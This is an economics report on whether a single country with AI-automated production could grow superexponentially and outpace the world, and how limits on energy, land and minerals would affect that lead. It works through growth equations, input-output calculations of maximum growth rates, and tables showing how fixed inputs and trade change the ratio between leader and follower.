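# Energy, land and mineral limits on one economy's superexponential expansion

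## The question and the growth model behind it

Superexponential growth is growth whose rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In recent history, national economies have instead grown at a fairly steady rate, doubling their output roughly every 30 years. Some economists and AI researchers think this could change if AI systems and robots did all the work that people now do. Such an economy might double in a year or less, and the first country to get there might outgrow all the others.

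That economy would still consist of power stations, mines, chip factories and robots, which need electricity, land, water and minerals. A country has limited amounts of these within its borders. Researchers disagree about whether a fast-growing country would use up its own supply and come to depend on foreign sellers. They also disagree about how scarcity would affect its lead, meaning the ratio of its output to that of a rival or the rest of the world.

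One economy's lead over others can widen and last. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), output per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The Industrial Revolution sped up British growth long before its benefits spread to the rest of the world.

### Why replacing labour would change growth

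Adding machines alone does not keep an economy growing, because somebody has to run them. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The elasticity is high for butter and margarine, because a baker who runs short of butter can switch to margarine, but close to zero for flour and ovens, because a second oven does not help a baker who is short of flour. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input takes a growing share of costs and increasingly holds back output.

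Trammell and Korinek (2023) write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the elasticity of substitution between machines and human labour is currently no higher than one. Machines accumulate but workers do not, so sustained growth has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. That technology has advanced at about 2 per cent a year in the developed world.

AI that could do human work would remove this brake. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that the chips and robots that replaced workers would be capital goods, so an economy could manufacture its own workforce. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have no one to staff them. With robot workers, extra factories would be worth building, and their output could go into still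 more factories and robots.

This loop alone gives fast growth, but not superexponential growth. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek review, machines substitute perfectly for people, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays at 0.5 and the economy reinvests everything, the stock of machines grows by half every year, which is exponential growth. Growth becomes superexponential only if A also rises, because better technology lets each machine build more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to expect A to rise. Doubling the industry that makes AI and robots would double both the number of factories and the number of AI researchers looking for efficiencies, so output would more than double. In their account, the loop runs until natural resources become scarce.

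*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple test of whether the loop is strong enough. Suppose a technology's level rises by 1 per cent while outside inputs stay fixed. If the yearly improvement then rises by less than 1 per cent, growth dies away. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates. For AI research, the paper's rough calculation is that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-unit gain in model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. It puts the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and rising. The calculation covers AI software and is of little use for judging mines and factories. The paper also allows for software advancing rapidly while the wider economy does not.

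Output can also feed back into research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes superexponential when this economic loop and the technological one together outweigh diminishing returns to research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors sends output towards infinity within six years.

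Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a historical precedent of sorts. For most of the last 10,000 years, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900, though the early figures are rough. Around 1880 richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AI workers would restore the link between output and ideas, because an economy could use more output to make more of them.

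Most economists expect much slower growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth was 2.5 per cent a year, at which the economy doubles about every 28 years. Under a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median rose only to 3.5 per cent. A companion post of the same title from the Forecasting Research Institute puts the economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under that scenario at 1 to 7 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, the economy would take about ten years to double. Many of the economists' reasons concern slow adoption and ageing populations, but some are physical: limited supplies of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and factories.

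These forecasts do not refute the growth loop, because the scenario described what AI could do and respondents were free to assume that firms and regulators would be slow to use it. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would progress. Physical limits are part of the disagreement about economic effects.

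### One equation and two countries

The argument that one country could pull away from the rest rests on a short equation. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 study of explosive growth, set it out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time, and the constant k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

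If k = 0.02 and two countries start at 2 and 1, the larger initially grows at 4 per cent a period and the smaller at 2 per cent. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

| Period | Larger country | Smaller country | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 |

After 20 periods, a twofold lead has grown to sixfold, and four periods later it is 26-fold. If both countries had grown exponentially at the same rate, the lead would have stayed twofold. Binder's example of a head start assumes exponential growth too. If output doubles every year and one country starts two years early, it produces four times as much as its rival for as long as both keep doubling.

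The result depends heavily on how sharply growth accelerates. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) guesses, based on how costs have fallen with experience in other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Davidson's equation is at the fast end of that range. At the slow end, if the larger country again starts at 4 per cent growth a period, its output would rise from 2 to only about 2.3 times the smaller country's over 20 periods.

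The example also assumes that the two countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If the smaller country finds a partner of size 1.5 and the two trade freely, they count as one economy of size 2.5 in the equation and outgrow the country of size 2. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass one half if it led in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

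Davidson is most troubled by the objection that a follower can copy inventions the leader had to work for. The objection also applies to physical production. Most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials lie outside any one country, so a leader with abundant AI would gain a great deal by selling AI services abroad and letting other countries supply the rest. New robots would then appear in many countries at once. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated government effort, and Davidson leaves open whether any government would make it.

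### From doublings to physical inputs

The equation does not include land, ore or electricity. It represents output as a single number, and more output leads to further output. Davidson acknowledges that this is a simplification, because real growth needs many distinct products, from roads to chip-making machines, and no country makes all of them. In Davidson's illustration, suddenly cutting off trade might temporarily reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level, though a country expecting to double its output every year might accept that loss. *The Industrial Explosion* likewise sets resource constraints aside "for simplicity" when it works out how growth would accelerate.

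The omission matters because the larger country's output in the example becomes infinite at period 25. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation can at most describe growth until something stops it.

Five doublings make output 32 times as large, and ten make it 1,024 times as large. If each unit of output needs as much electricity and copper as before, demand for both rises by the same factor. Greater efficiency reduces that increase. For example, an economy that halved its copper use per unit of output would need 16 times as much copper after five doublings, instead of 32. To hold total copper use flat, it would have to halve the copper in each unit of output every time output doubled.

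The multiplication applies to physical output, which Binder counts. GDP is a poor guide because it values goods at prices that would change radically in an automated economy. A country could raise its GDP considerably with better software and hardly any extra copper, but it could not double its stock of factories that way.

The pace of expansion matters as much as its size. The larger country in the example takes 12.5 periods to double the first time and about 0.8 of a period to double the fifth time. During the fifth doubling, it has to add as much capacity as it had built in all the time before it.

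Three kinds of physical limit affect a leader differently. One is a ceiling, the total amount of something that exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy production at about 0.01 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Energy use could therefore grow about 10,000-fold, or a little over 13 doublings, before it matched all of that sunlight. Sunlight and land area are fixed inputs, meaning that production needs them and no investment can increase their quantity. A ceiling affects how long a lead lasts. Davidson expects a leader that reached the limits of technology to stop growing while others caught up, unless it had used its lead to seize new resources, especially in space.

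A speed limit restricts how fast people or machines can bring an input into use, however much of it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that new power plants and high-technology factories take about one to three years to build, even without permit delays. If demand for electricity doubles every year and a plant takes two years to build, builders starting today must plan for four times today's demand. Speed limits most constrain whoever is growing fastest, and they can slow growth while the ceiling is still far away.

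The third kind is a location limit, where the input exists, perhaps in plenty, but in someone else's territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's global energy use. But a crowded country without deserts can use that sunlight only by building abroad or buying the energy from others. Its suppliers may then hold supplier leverage, the power to win concessions by threatening to withhold an input or raise its price. Their leverage depends on how quickly the buyer can find another seller or a substitute, so it is greatest where the elasticity of substitution is low.

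There are three competing views of what these limits would do. Binder, along with MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that there is enough energy and minerals for the economy to double many times, so a leader could pull far ahead before physical limits stopped it. An opposing view, based on growth models with a fixed input, is that land or energy would replace labour as the scarce input, slowing the leader and narrowing its lead. Others argue that once machines make almost everything else cheap, power will go to whoever controls the inputs that remain scarce, whether that is the leader or the countries that supply it.

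## The view that physical inputs are ample for many doublings

An automated economy would eventually reach natural limits, but several researchers think it would reach them too late to help the countries it had left behind. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has long studied how AI would change economies, made the general case in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He argues that once machines can build more machines, industry keeps expanding until it has no room for more solar panels, cannot shed more heat or runs out of metals. He calls that "a very high bar". *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, estimates how fast such an economy could grow and how much rising mining costs would slow it. Davidson's essay for Forethought answers the separate worry that no country makes everything it needs.

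### The record so far

People have often predicted that oil or some mineral would soon run short. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that miners have so far avoided such shortages by improving their methods and turning to lower-grade ores. He also mentions Japan, which grew rich with few natural resources per person because it had many people and advanced technology. If machines could do people's work, other countries could use them to expand their workforces. But Japan buys much of its fuel and ore abroad, so its success shows that a country can do without resources of its own while others are willing to sell.

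Forethought argues in *The Industrial Explosion* that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because producers used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. A reader objected in the comments that, for most of history, populations were as large as their land could feed. Davidson, a co-author, replied that for at least the past few hundred years societies have spent only a minority of their output on raw materials. If materials had been a hard cap, people would have put everything into getting more of them, since nothing else could have raised output.

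The reader estimated that the economy has grown between 10,000-fold and 100,000-fold over the last 10,000 years, and so would be surprised by a resource bottleneck during the next tenfold expansion (a little over three doublings). The reader would not be particularly surprised by one somewhere in the next thousandfold expansion (about ten doublings), but still put its probability below one half. That seems a sensible way to read the history, and it weakens Davidson's argument less than one might expect, because three doublings that a rival does not share multiply a lead by eight.

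Davidson also conceded that the elasticity of substitution between raw materials and other inputs is probably below one, so a shortage of materials would hold back output. The defence is that a bigger economy has more labour and machinery to get more materials. That is a good answer if there are too few copper mines, but it doesn't help if there is too little land or if the copper is in another country.

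Shulman expects that once the machines had multiplied as far as natural resources allowed, access to those resources would come to matter more for economic and military power than a country's population or skills.

### How to calculate the fastest possible growth

Binder's calculation relies on accounting rather than history. It starts from an input-output table, which records what every industry in a country buys from every other industry. The American table for 2017 covers 398 industries and shows, for instance, how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars.

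Car makers use up steel, but they also need presses and buildings that last for years. Binder therefore adds a capital matrix, which records the equipment and structures each industry needs to produce a dollar of output a year, and a depreciation matrix, which records how much of that capital wears out annually. Typically, 10 to 20 per cent of equipment and 2 to 4 per cent of structures wear out each year. Binder also counts the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

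A toy economy with two products shows how the pieces fit together. It makes fuel and machines, and the numbers are invented.

| To produce one unit a year | Fuel used up | Machines in place | Machines worn out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Machines | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose this economy produces 100 machines and 50 units of fuel a year. The machine makers burn all the fuel. Each industry needs 100 machines, so the economy has 200, of which 20 wear out each year. If nobody consumes anything, the stock grows by 80 machines a year, or 40 per cent. Both industries can expand at that rate and keep the same proportions.

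For any number of industries, the condition is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the inputs that production uses up, D the capital that wears out, and B the capital that must be in place, while g is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes therefore goes into current production, replacements or new capacity, and none goes to consumption or exports.

The mix of industries matters because machines can't run without fuel. The economy needs a mix in which every industry can grow at the same rate with no output left over. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices, guarantees that one such mix has positive output in every industry and gives the largest growth rate, g. This is the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate.

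The toy economy also illustrates that worse deposits do serious harm only in an industry that already ties up a lot of capital. Suppose the easy wells run dry, and each unit of fuel now takes four machines instead of two. Making 100 machines a year then requires 300 in place. Thirty of the new machines replace those that wear out, leaving 70 to expand the stock, and growth falls from 40 to 23 per cent. If fuel instead stays easy to get, but poorer ore raises the number of machines needed in copper mines from 4 of the original 200 to 8, growth slips only to 39 per cent.

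### What the calculation gives

In the full model, robots and computers replace all workers. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four full-time employees, and that $425,000 of data-centre equipment does the cognitive work of about 130. Binder adds robot making and computing to the table as two industries with their own needs for metal, electronics and power.

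The answer also depends on how hard factories run. Binder's main benchmark is "emergency" utilisation, from a Census Bureau survey of what plants could produce running day and night, as in wartime, with realistic maintenance stops. The table adds one assumption at a time. The rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| Assumption added | Growth rate a year, current operation | Growth rate a year, emergency utilisation | Growth rate a year, no stops at all | Doubling time, emergency utilisation |
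|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| New capital takes time to come into use | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

Replacing the workers slows growth surprisingly little. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the growth rate in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would still double in a year and a half.

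While a factory is being built, the materials already in it produce nothing. This delay is a larger loss in an economy that doubles every year than it is today. The table assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. An average of six months corresponds to roughly a year of construction, because materials arrive gradually and the last of them are in place only briefly before the factory opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average delay for structures were two years, that alone would cut the rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

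Consumption has the largest effect. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people weigh consuming now against consuming more later, which Binder offers only as an illustration. Rivalry between countries might increase reinvestment. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. No plausible difference in the quality of their metal ores would produce such a large gap so quickly.

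Today's energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. At 1.2 years per doubling, that would take only about 16 years.

These rates apply to an economy that has already reorganised for growth. Construction would rise from 4.7 per cent of American output today to 19.5 per cent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. That shift takes time, and in a later essay Binder estimates that electricity generation would need about four years to double the first time.

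Binder nevertheless regards the figures as conservative, because they hold technology fixed. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a sequel, estimates how fast the economy could grow if producers chose existing methods to suit cheap robot labour. They could do without offices and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years would be a negligible part of such a fast-growing economy for most of its life. They could also bring back old methods. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might beat a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

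The sequel does not recalculate resource depletion, even though the new methods would use a different mix of materials. If equipment wore out sooner, the economy might use more metal per unit of output than the slower version did, unless it recycled the scrap.

### The assumption of full automation

All these rates assume that machines can do the work. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen, and acknowledges that they may be right. Growth at these rates would require automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, but not replacing doctors or babysitters.

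Binder argues that if humans still had to do one industrial task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This estimate is generous because it assumes that anyone can do the remaining tasks. The last tasks to be automated may well be ones that take years to learn.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, since a maximum growth rate is useful for ruling out faster growth. A maximum of 5 per cent a year would have ended the debate about outgrowing the world. The calculated maximum was 59 per cent or more before consumption, so anyone who expects slow growth needs a reason other than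 the time machinery takes to reproduce itself.

### Poorer ore and costlier oil

As miners exhaust the best deposits, they dig deeper and process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder represents this by raising the capital that mining needs and solving the model again. The next table leaves out construction delays and consumption. It starts from 0.79 a year, the rate at emergency utilisation with robot and computing costs included.

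| Industry whose capital needs rise | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other metal ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| All of these together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

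Oil and gas cause most of the decline because their producers own far more capital than the rest of the mining industry. Fuel mattered more than copper in the toy economy for the same reason. Copper miners and the industries next to them in the table own so little capital that a twentyfold increase lowers the growth rate by only 0.04.

Binder expects far less than a twentyfold increase for the main metals. Over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two to three times as much capital per tonne, and mining iron about one and a half times as much. Together these would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would be gone once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that switched to electricity instead would take closer to two years than one to double.

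Even in the table's worst case, with all mining 20 times as capital-intensive, the economy doubles in about four years, compared with about 30 for national economies recently. This is the best evidence for the view that inputs are ample. If scarcity takes the form of gradually rising extraction costs, those costs would have to rise enormously to slow growth to recent rates.

But scarcity can also cut off supply entirely. A mining company with poor ore can buy more machinery, while a factory whose supplier has stopped shipping a metal has nothing to process. In Binder's model, every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so production stops if one input is completely removed, however cheap it used to be. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so large cost increases do little to slow overall growth. That is a good argument about price rises, but mining's small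 share of output is little guide to what would happen if deliveries stopped.

The categories are also broad. One row combines iron with gold, silver and various minor ores, so a shortage of a single rare metal would hardly show up in it. Assuming fixed recipes exaggerates the danger in one respect because, as Binder points out, real manufacturers would economise or switch materials. How quickly they could do so depends on the particular material, so it can't be estimated from a table of broad industries.

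### One country's territory

The growth rates come from American production methods, but the estimates of how fast ore and oil become harder to extract use reserves and resources for the whole world. A single country has only some of those deposits, but it also has only some of the world's demand.

Suppose the United States, with a quarter of world output, grows fivefold while other economies don't grow, and that material use rises in proportion to output. World output then doubles. If the United States could buy from every deposit on Earth, its economy could double more than twice with the depletion that Binder associates with one doubling. If it had to rely on domestic deposits, shortages might come much sooner, or later for minerals it has in abundance, and world totals are not enough to tell which.

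The model describes a closed economy that makes everything it uses, but it doesn't test self-sufficiency because it assumes that the ore is there to mine. Binder ran a simpler version, with free labour, for 18 rich countries. Excluding two with unreliable data, the average rate was 0.54 a year, the same as the American rate from that data. Japan's rate was 0.50 and Norway's was 0.45, although Norway has far more oil and gas. A country's rate depends on how much capital its industries use, and hardly at all on its underground resources.

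In the later essay, Binder claims that without the need for labour, "many countries have raw materials enough for an enormous industrial base". This is plausible for very large countries, but the essay gives no national figures to support it. If many countries do have enough raw materials, a late starter can expand as fast as the leader did, and the leader's advantage comes from having started first or reinvested more.

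### Doing without foreign suppliers

Davidson's Forethought essay considers a leader that does lack something essential, using computer chips as the example. Companies in many countries carry out different steps of chip production, and no country could do all of them alone without a severe initial loss of productivity. If the United States were cut off from its suppliers, it would have to rediscover the knowledge of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines able to print the most advanced chips.

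Davidson's reply supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half of what remained, and would still be on course to outgrow the others. It would therefore have a strong bargaining position, and could offer to keep trading on terms that spared everyone the loss but left it free to pull ahead.

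The economy could also withdraw from trade gradually. Its output would then never fall, though it would grow more slowly for a time than if it had kept trading. Davidson considers this course more likely. A government that would never accept a recession for the sake of future dominance might accept slightly slower growth.

A sudden break would hurt for longer than the few weeks of slower growth that Davidson suggests. An economy that has shrunk to a third of its size needs about 1.6 doublings to recover, which would take nearly two years at Binder's rate of 1.2 years per doubling. A few weeks would fit an economy that doubled every week or so, but growth would not be that fast in the early years of automation, when dependence on foreign suppliers would be greatest.

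The reply also relies on everyone losing the same proportion of output. Suppose the leader produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world 40, and that the others stop trading with the leader but keep trading among themselves. If the leader's output falls to 20 and theirs falls only to 27, the leader's share drops from 60 to 43 per cent. By Davidson's reasoning, the others could then outgrow it. Whether the losses would be this uneven depends on who supplies what, and on how many of the leader's suppliers keep trading with one another.

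If a country lost access to advanced chips, the loss might be temporary, because a country with an enormous supply of AI researchers could presumably rediscover how to make them. Research cannot create an ore deposit, so a country without one has to find a substitute, extract the metal from much poorer rock, recycle what it already has or keep buying. Davidson's argument is therefore more convincing for imported know-how than for imported minerals. Withdrawing gradually would give the leader time to build stockpiles and redesign its products, but during those years it would still need its suppliers to sell.

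## The view that fixed inputs slow the leader and narrow its lead

In Binder's model, an economy with poorer ore can keep growing by building more mining machinery. The opposing view starts from inputs that no amount of machinery can increase. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *AGI Scenarios*, give land, space, minerals and solar radiation as examples, and argue that these become the scarce inputs once AI makes labour plentiful. They do not include computer chips, which may be scarce for some years but can be increased by building more factories.

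### Why growth slows

Suppose that machines, including robots and computers, do all the work. If K is the number of machines and R the quantity of the fixed input, a standard equation for output is:

Y = K^a R^(1−a)

The number a lies between zero and one. In a competitive market the owners of R receive a share 1 − a of everything the economy produces, so if a is 0.9 they receive 10 per cent.

Doubling both K and R doubles output, because it creates a second copy of the economy, but doubling K alone multiplies output by only 1.87. After four doublings of K alone, there are 16 times as many machines but only about 12 times as much output. The average machine produces 24 per cent less than before because it has a sixteenth as much land or energy to work with.

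This slows growth because new machines come out of output. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at the rate:

g = s(R/K)^(1−a) − d

As K rises and R stays the same, the first term shrinks. Growth ends when the economy builds only enough machines to replace the worn-out ones.

How soon that happens depends on R's share. Suppose each machine can at first produce one new machine a year, the economy reinvests 70 per cent of output, and 10 per cent of machines wear out annually. Machines then multiply at a rate of 0.60 a year, close to Binder's estimate. If R's share is 10 per cent, the rate is still 0.43 after the number of machines has doubled four times, and growth ends after about 28 doublings. If R's share is 30 per cent, growth ends after about nine doublings, with output 94 times its starting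 level.

Investors would probably stop adding machines sooner. In Korinek and Suh's model, households add machines only while the return on one more covers wear and their preference for consuming now. The model's fully automated economy settles at 18 per cent growth a year without a fixed input, but if an input is fixed and technology does not improve, the stock of machines approaches a maximum and growth falls towards zero.

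### How easily machines can replace the fixed input

The equation above has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which means that enough machines can make up for any shortage of R. If the elasticity is 0.5 and R's share again starts at 10 per cent, the equation becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.9/K + 0.1/R)

Here K and R are multiples of their starting amounts. With 16 times as many machines, output is 6.4 times its starting level and R's owners receive 64 per cent of income. With unlimited machines the first fraction disappears but the 0.1 remains, so output can never exceed ten times its starting level. With the same reinvestment and wear as before, growth ends when output is 8.7 times its starting level, just over three doublings.

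*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes the same kind of ceiling, with human labour as the scarce input. Automation would remove that ceiling, but a fixed natural input could impose another.

The height of the ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity, as these calculations show.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 16 times the machines (R's share starts at 10%) | Highest possible output (R's share starts at 10%) | Highest possible output (R's share starts at 1%) |
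|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 6.4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10.9 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| 1 | 12.1 times | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Nobody has measured the share of fixed inputs in an automated economy, or the elasticity of substitution between those inputs and machines. Korinek and Suh use a share of 10 per cent as an illustration. Mining is about 1 per cent of American output today, but that figure leaves out land and sunlight. The usual estimates of the elasticity, between 0.45 and 0.87, describe how readily machines replace workers in today's economy, not how readily they would replace land or ore.

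Those who think inputs are ample can argue that producers find substitutes, and find more the longer they have to look. This argument is strong for any single material. A low elasticity for copper, for example, does not limit the economy if aluminium can replace copper in many uses. R should therefore stand for all natural inputs together. The argument is weaker for these inputs as a whole, because every industrial process needs some energy and some space.

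### When better technology outweighs the fixed input

Efficiency can rise even if R is fixed. Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth adds a fixed input to several growth models to make them more conservative, and works out when technology overcomes the limit it imposes.

In the simplest case, technology makes machines more productive at a steady rate and R's share is 10 per cent. Over the long run, machines and output grow at the same rate, g. Because machines count for 0.9 in the equation, g equals 0.9 times the sum of g and the rate of technical progress, so g is nine times the rate of technical progress. Technology that improved by 2 per cent a year would sustain growth of 18 per cent a year. The fixed input stops growth from accelerating in this case, but growth is still very fast by today's standards.

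Growth can accelerate if machines also do the research. Suppose technology multiplies the output of the whole economy, and the level of technology doubles. The number of machines can then rise 1,024-fold before output per machine falls back to its original level. If research uses machines and R in the same proportions as production does, research effort rises 512-fold. Davidson uses an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on twentieth-century American research, which implies that once technology has doubled, each further percentage gain takes about eight times as much effort. The 512-fold increase in effort easily exceeds this, so growth speeds up.

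On the same assumptions, growth stops accelerating when R's share reaches a quarter. A doubling of technology then supports only 16 times as many machines and eight times as much research, which just offsets the greater difficulty of further advances. If research needs no fixed input, the threshold is about a third. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth above 30 per cent a year requires the inputs an economy can accumulate to have a combined exponent of at least 0.68. This leaves at most 0.32 for fixed inputs, which is close to the threshold of a third.

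Land's share of output in farming societies may have been near that threshold. Davidson cites an upper estimate of one-third, which the economist Michael Kremer based on sharecropping contracts. World growth seems to have accelerated anyway, though very slowly.

All of these thresholds assume an elasticity of one. If it is 0.5, better machines run into the same ceiling as more machines. The ceiling rises when technology gets more out of each unit of R, as when solar panels capture more of the sunlight falling on them. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as that efficiency improves, so for output to keep doubling every year, efficiency would have to double every year too. Some efficiencies have physical maximums; a solar panel, for example, cannot produce more energy than it receives.

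Davidson accepts that fixed physical resources will eventually cap output, but notes that none of the economy's huge number of essential tasks has yet permanently halted productivity growth. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 per cent world growth at less than one half, though he adds, "I have spent very little time thinking about this issue".

Erdil and Besiroglu used the historical record to estimate a roughly 40 per cent chance that a new bottleneck would appear before world growth became ten times faster. They then lowered that estimate, partly because built-up land could expand about a hundredfold and energy use about a thousandfold. They think fixed inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

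Their question, however, is whether growth would become explosive at all. An economy doubling every 1.2 years would expand a hundredfold in about eight years, after fewer than seven doublings. Even if there is plenty of room for explosive growth, the leader could therefore reach the limit within a decade.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, leaves out fixed inputs by default. Its production equation has a term for "land or natural resources", but the term has no effect unless users raise its exponent from 0, to a maximum of 0.3. At 0.3, 16 times as many machines and AI workers would produce about seven times the output.

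GATE also holds technology constant outside AI hardware and software. By default, it omits both the fixed input and the general technical progress that might overcome it. Epoch AI explains that including such progress could make growth superexponential, and that the model would then probably need limits on energy, heat and raw materials. The computing part of GATE has a heat limit, but fast growth in a default run is not evidence that land or minerals would be plentiful.

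### What a ceiling does to a lead

Suppose two countries have the same amount of R and the same technology, and do not trade. The elasticity is 0.5, and reinvestment and wear are as before. The leader automated about 15 years before the follower, so its output is eight times as large when the follower begins.

| Years since the follower automated | Leader's output | Follower's output | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
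| 0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

The leader is already short of R, so its extra machines add little. The follower still has plenty of R per machine and grows quickly. Both approach 8.7, so the lead disappears.

With an elasticity of one, the lead narrows much more slowly. If R's share is 10 per cent and the leader has eight times as many machines as the follower, the leader's machines multiply at a rate of 0.47 a year and the follower's at 0.60.

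The final lead depends on how much R each country has and how efficiently each uses it. A leader with three times the follower's R, and technology that gets 1.5 times as much from each unit, would end up 4.5 times as large. A follower with twice the leader's R and equal technology would overtake the leader and end up twice its size. A head start changes the final ratio only if the leader uses it to gain more R or keep better technology.

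That exception is the main weakness of the convergence argument, because catching up could take a long time. In Davidson's two-country equation from the start of this report, the larger country reaches an output of 50 in period 24, when it produces 26 times as much as the smaller country. If the larger country then can't grow any further, the smaller one is still only a tenth of its size in period 40 and doesn't catch up until period 49. If each period is a year, the leader has at least ten times its rival's output for 16 years, which it could use to claim resources in space or to stop the rival from growing.

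A follower that could copy the leader's technology would catch up sooner. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson mentions the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training methods, and doubts that any government could stop foreigners from obtaining new chips or robots and taking them apart. But a country that learned how to build a robot would still need time to build the factories to make millions of them.

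### If the leader can buy the fixed input

In the examples so far, each country uses only its own R. But a country can import ore and electricity, and its companies can lease foreign land. In the example with an eightfold lead, one more unit of R would add 64 times as much output in the leader as in the follower, so the leader can easily outbid local users.

If the two countries trade R freely, R moves to where the machinery is. The leader has 36 of the 37 units of machinery, so it ends up using 97 per cent of the combined R.

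| | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output without trade | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Output with trade | 13.1 | 0.4 | 36 |
| Income with trade, after payments for R | 8.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

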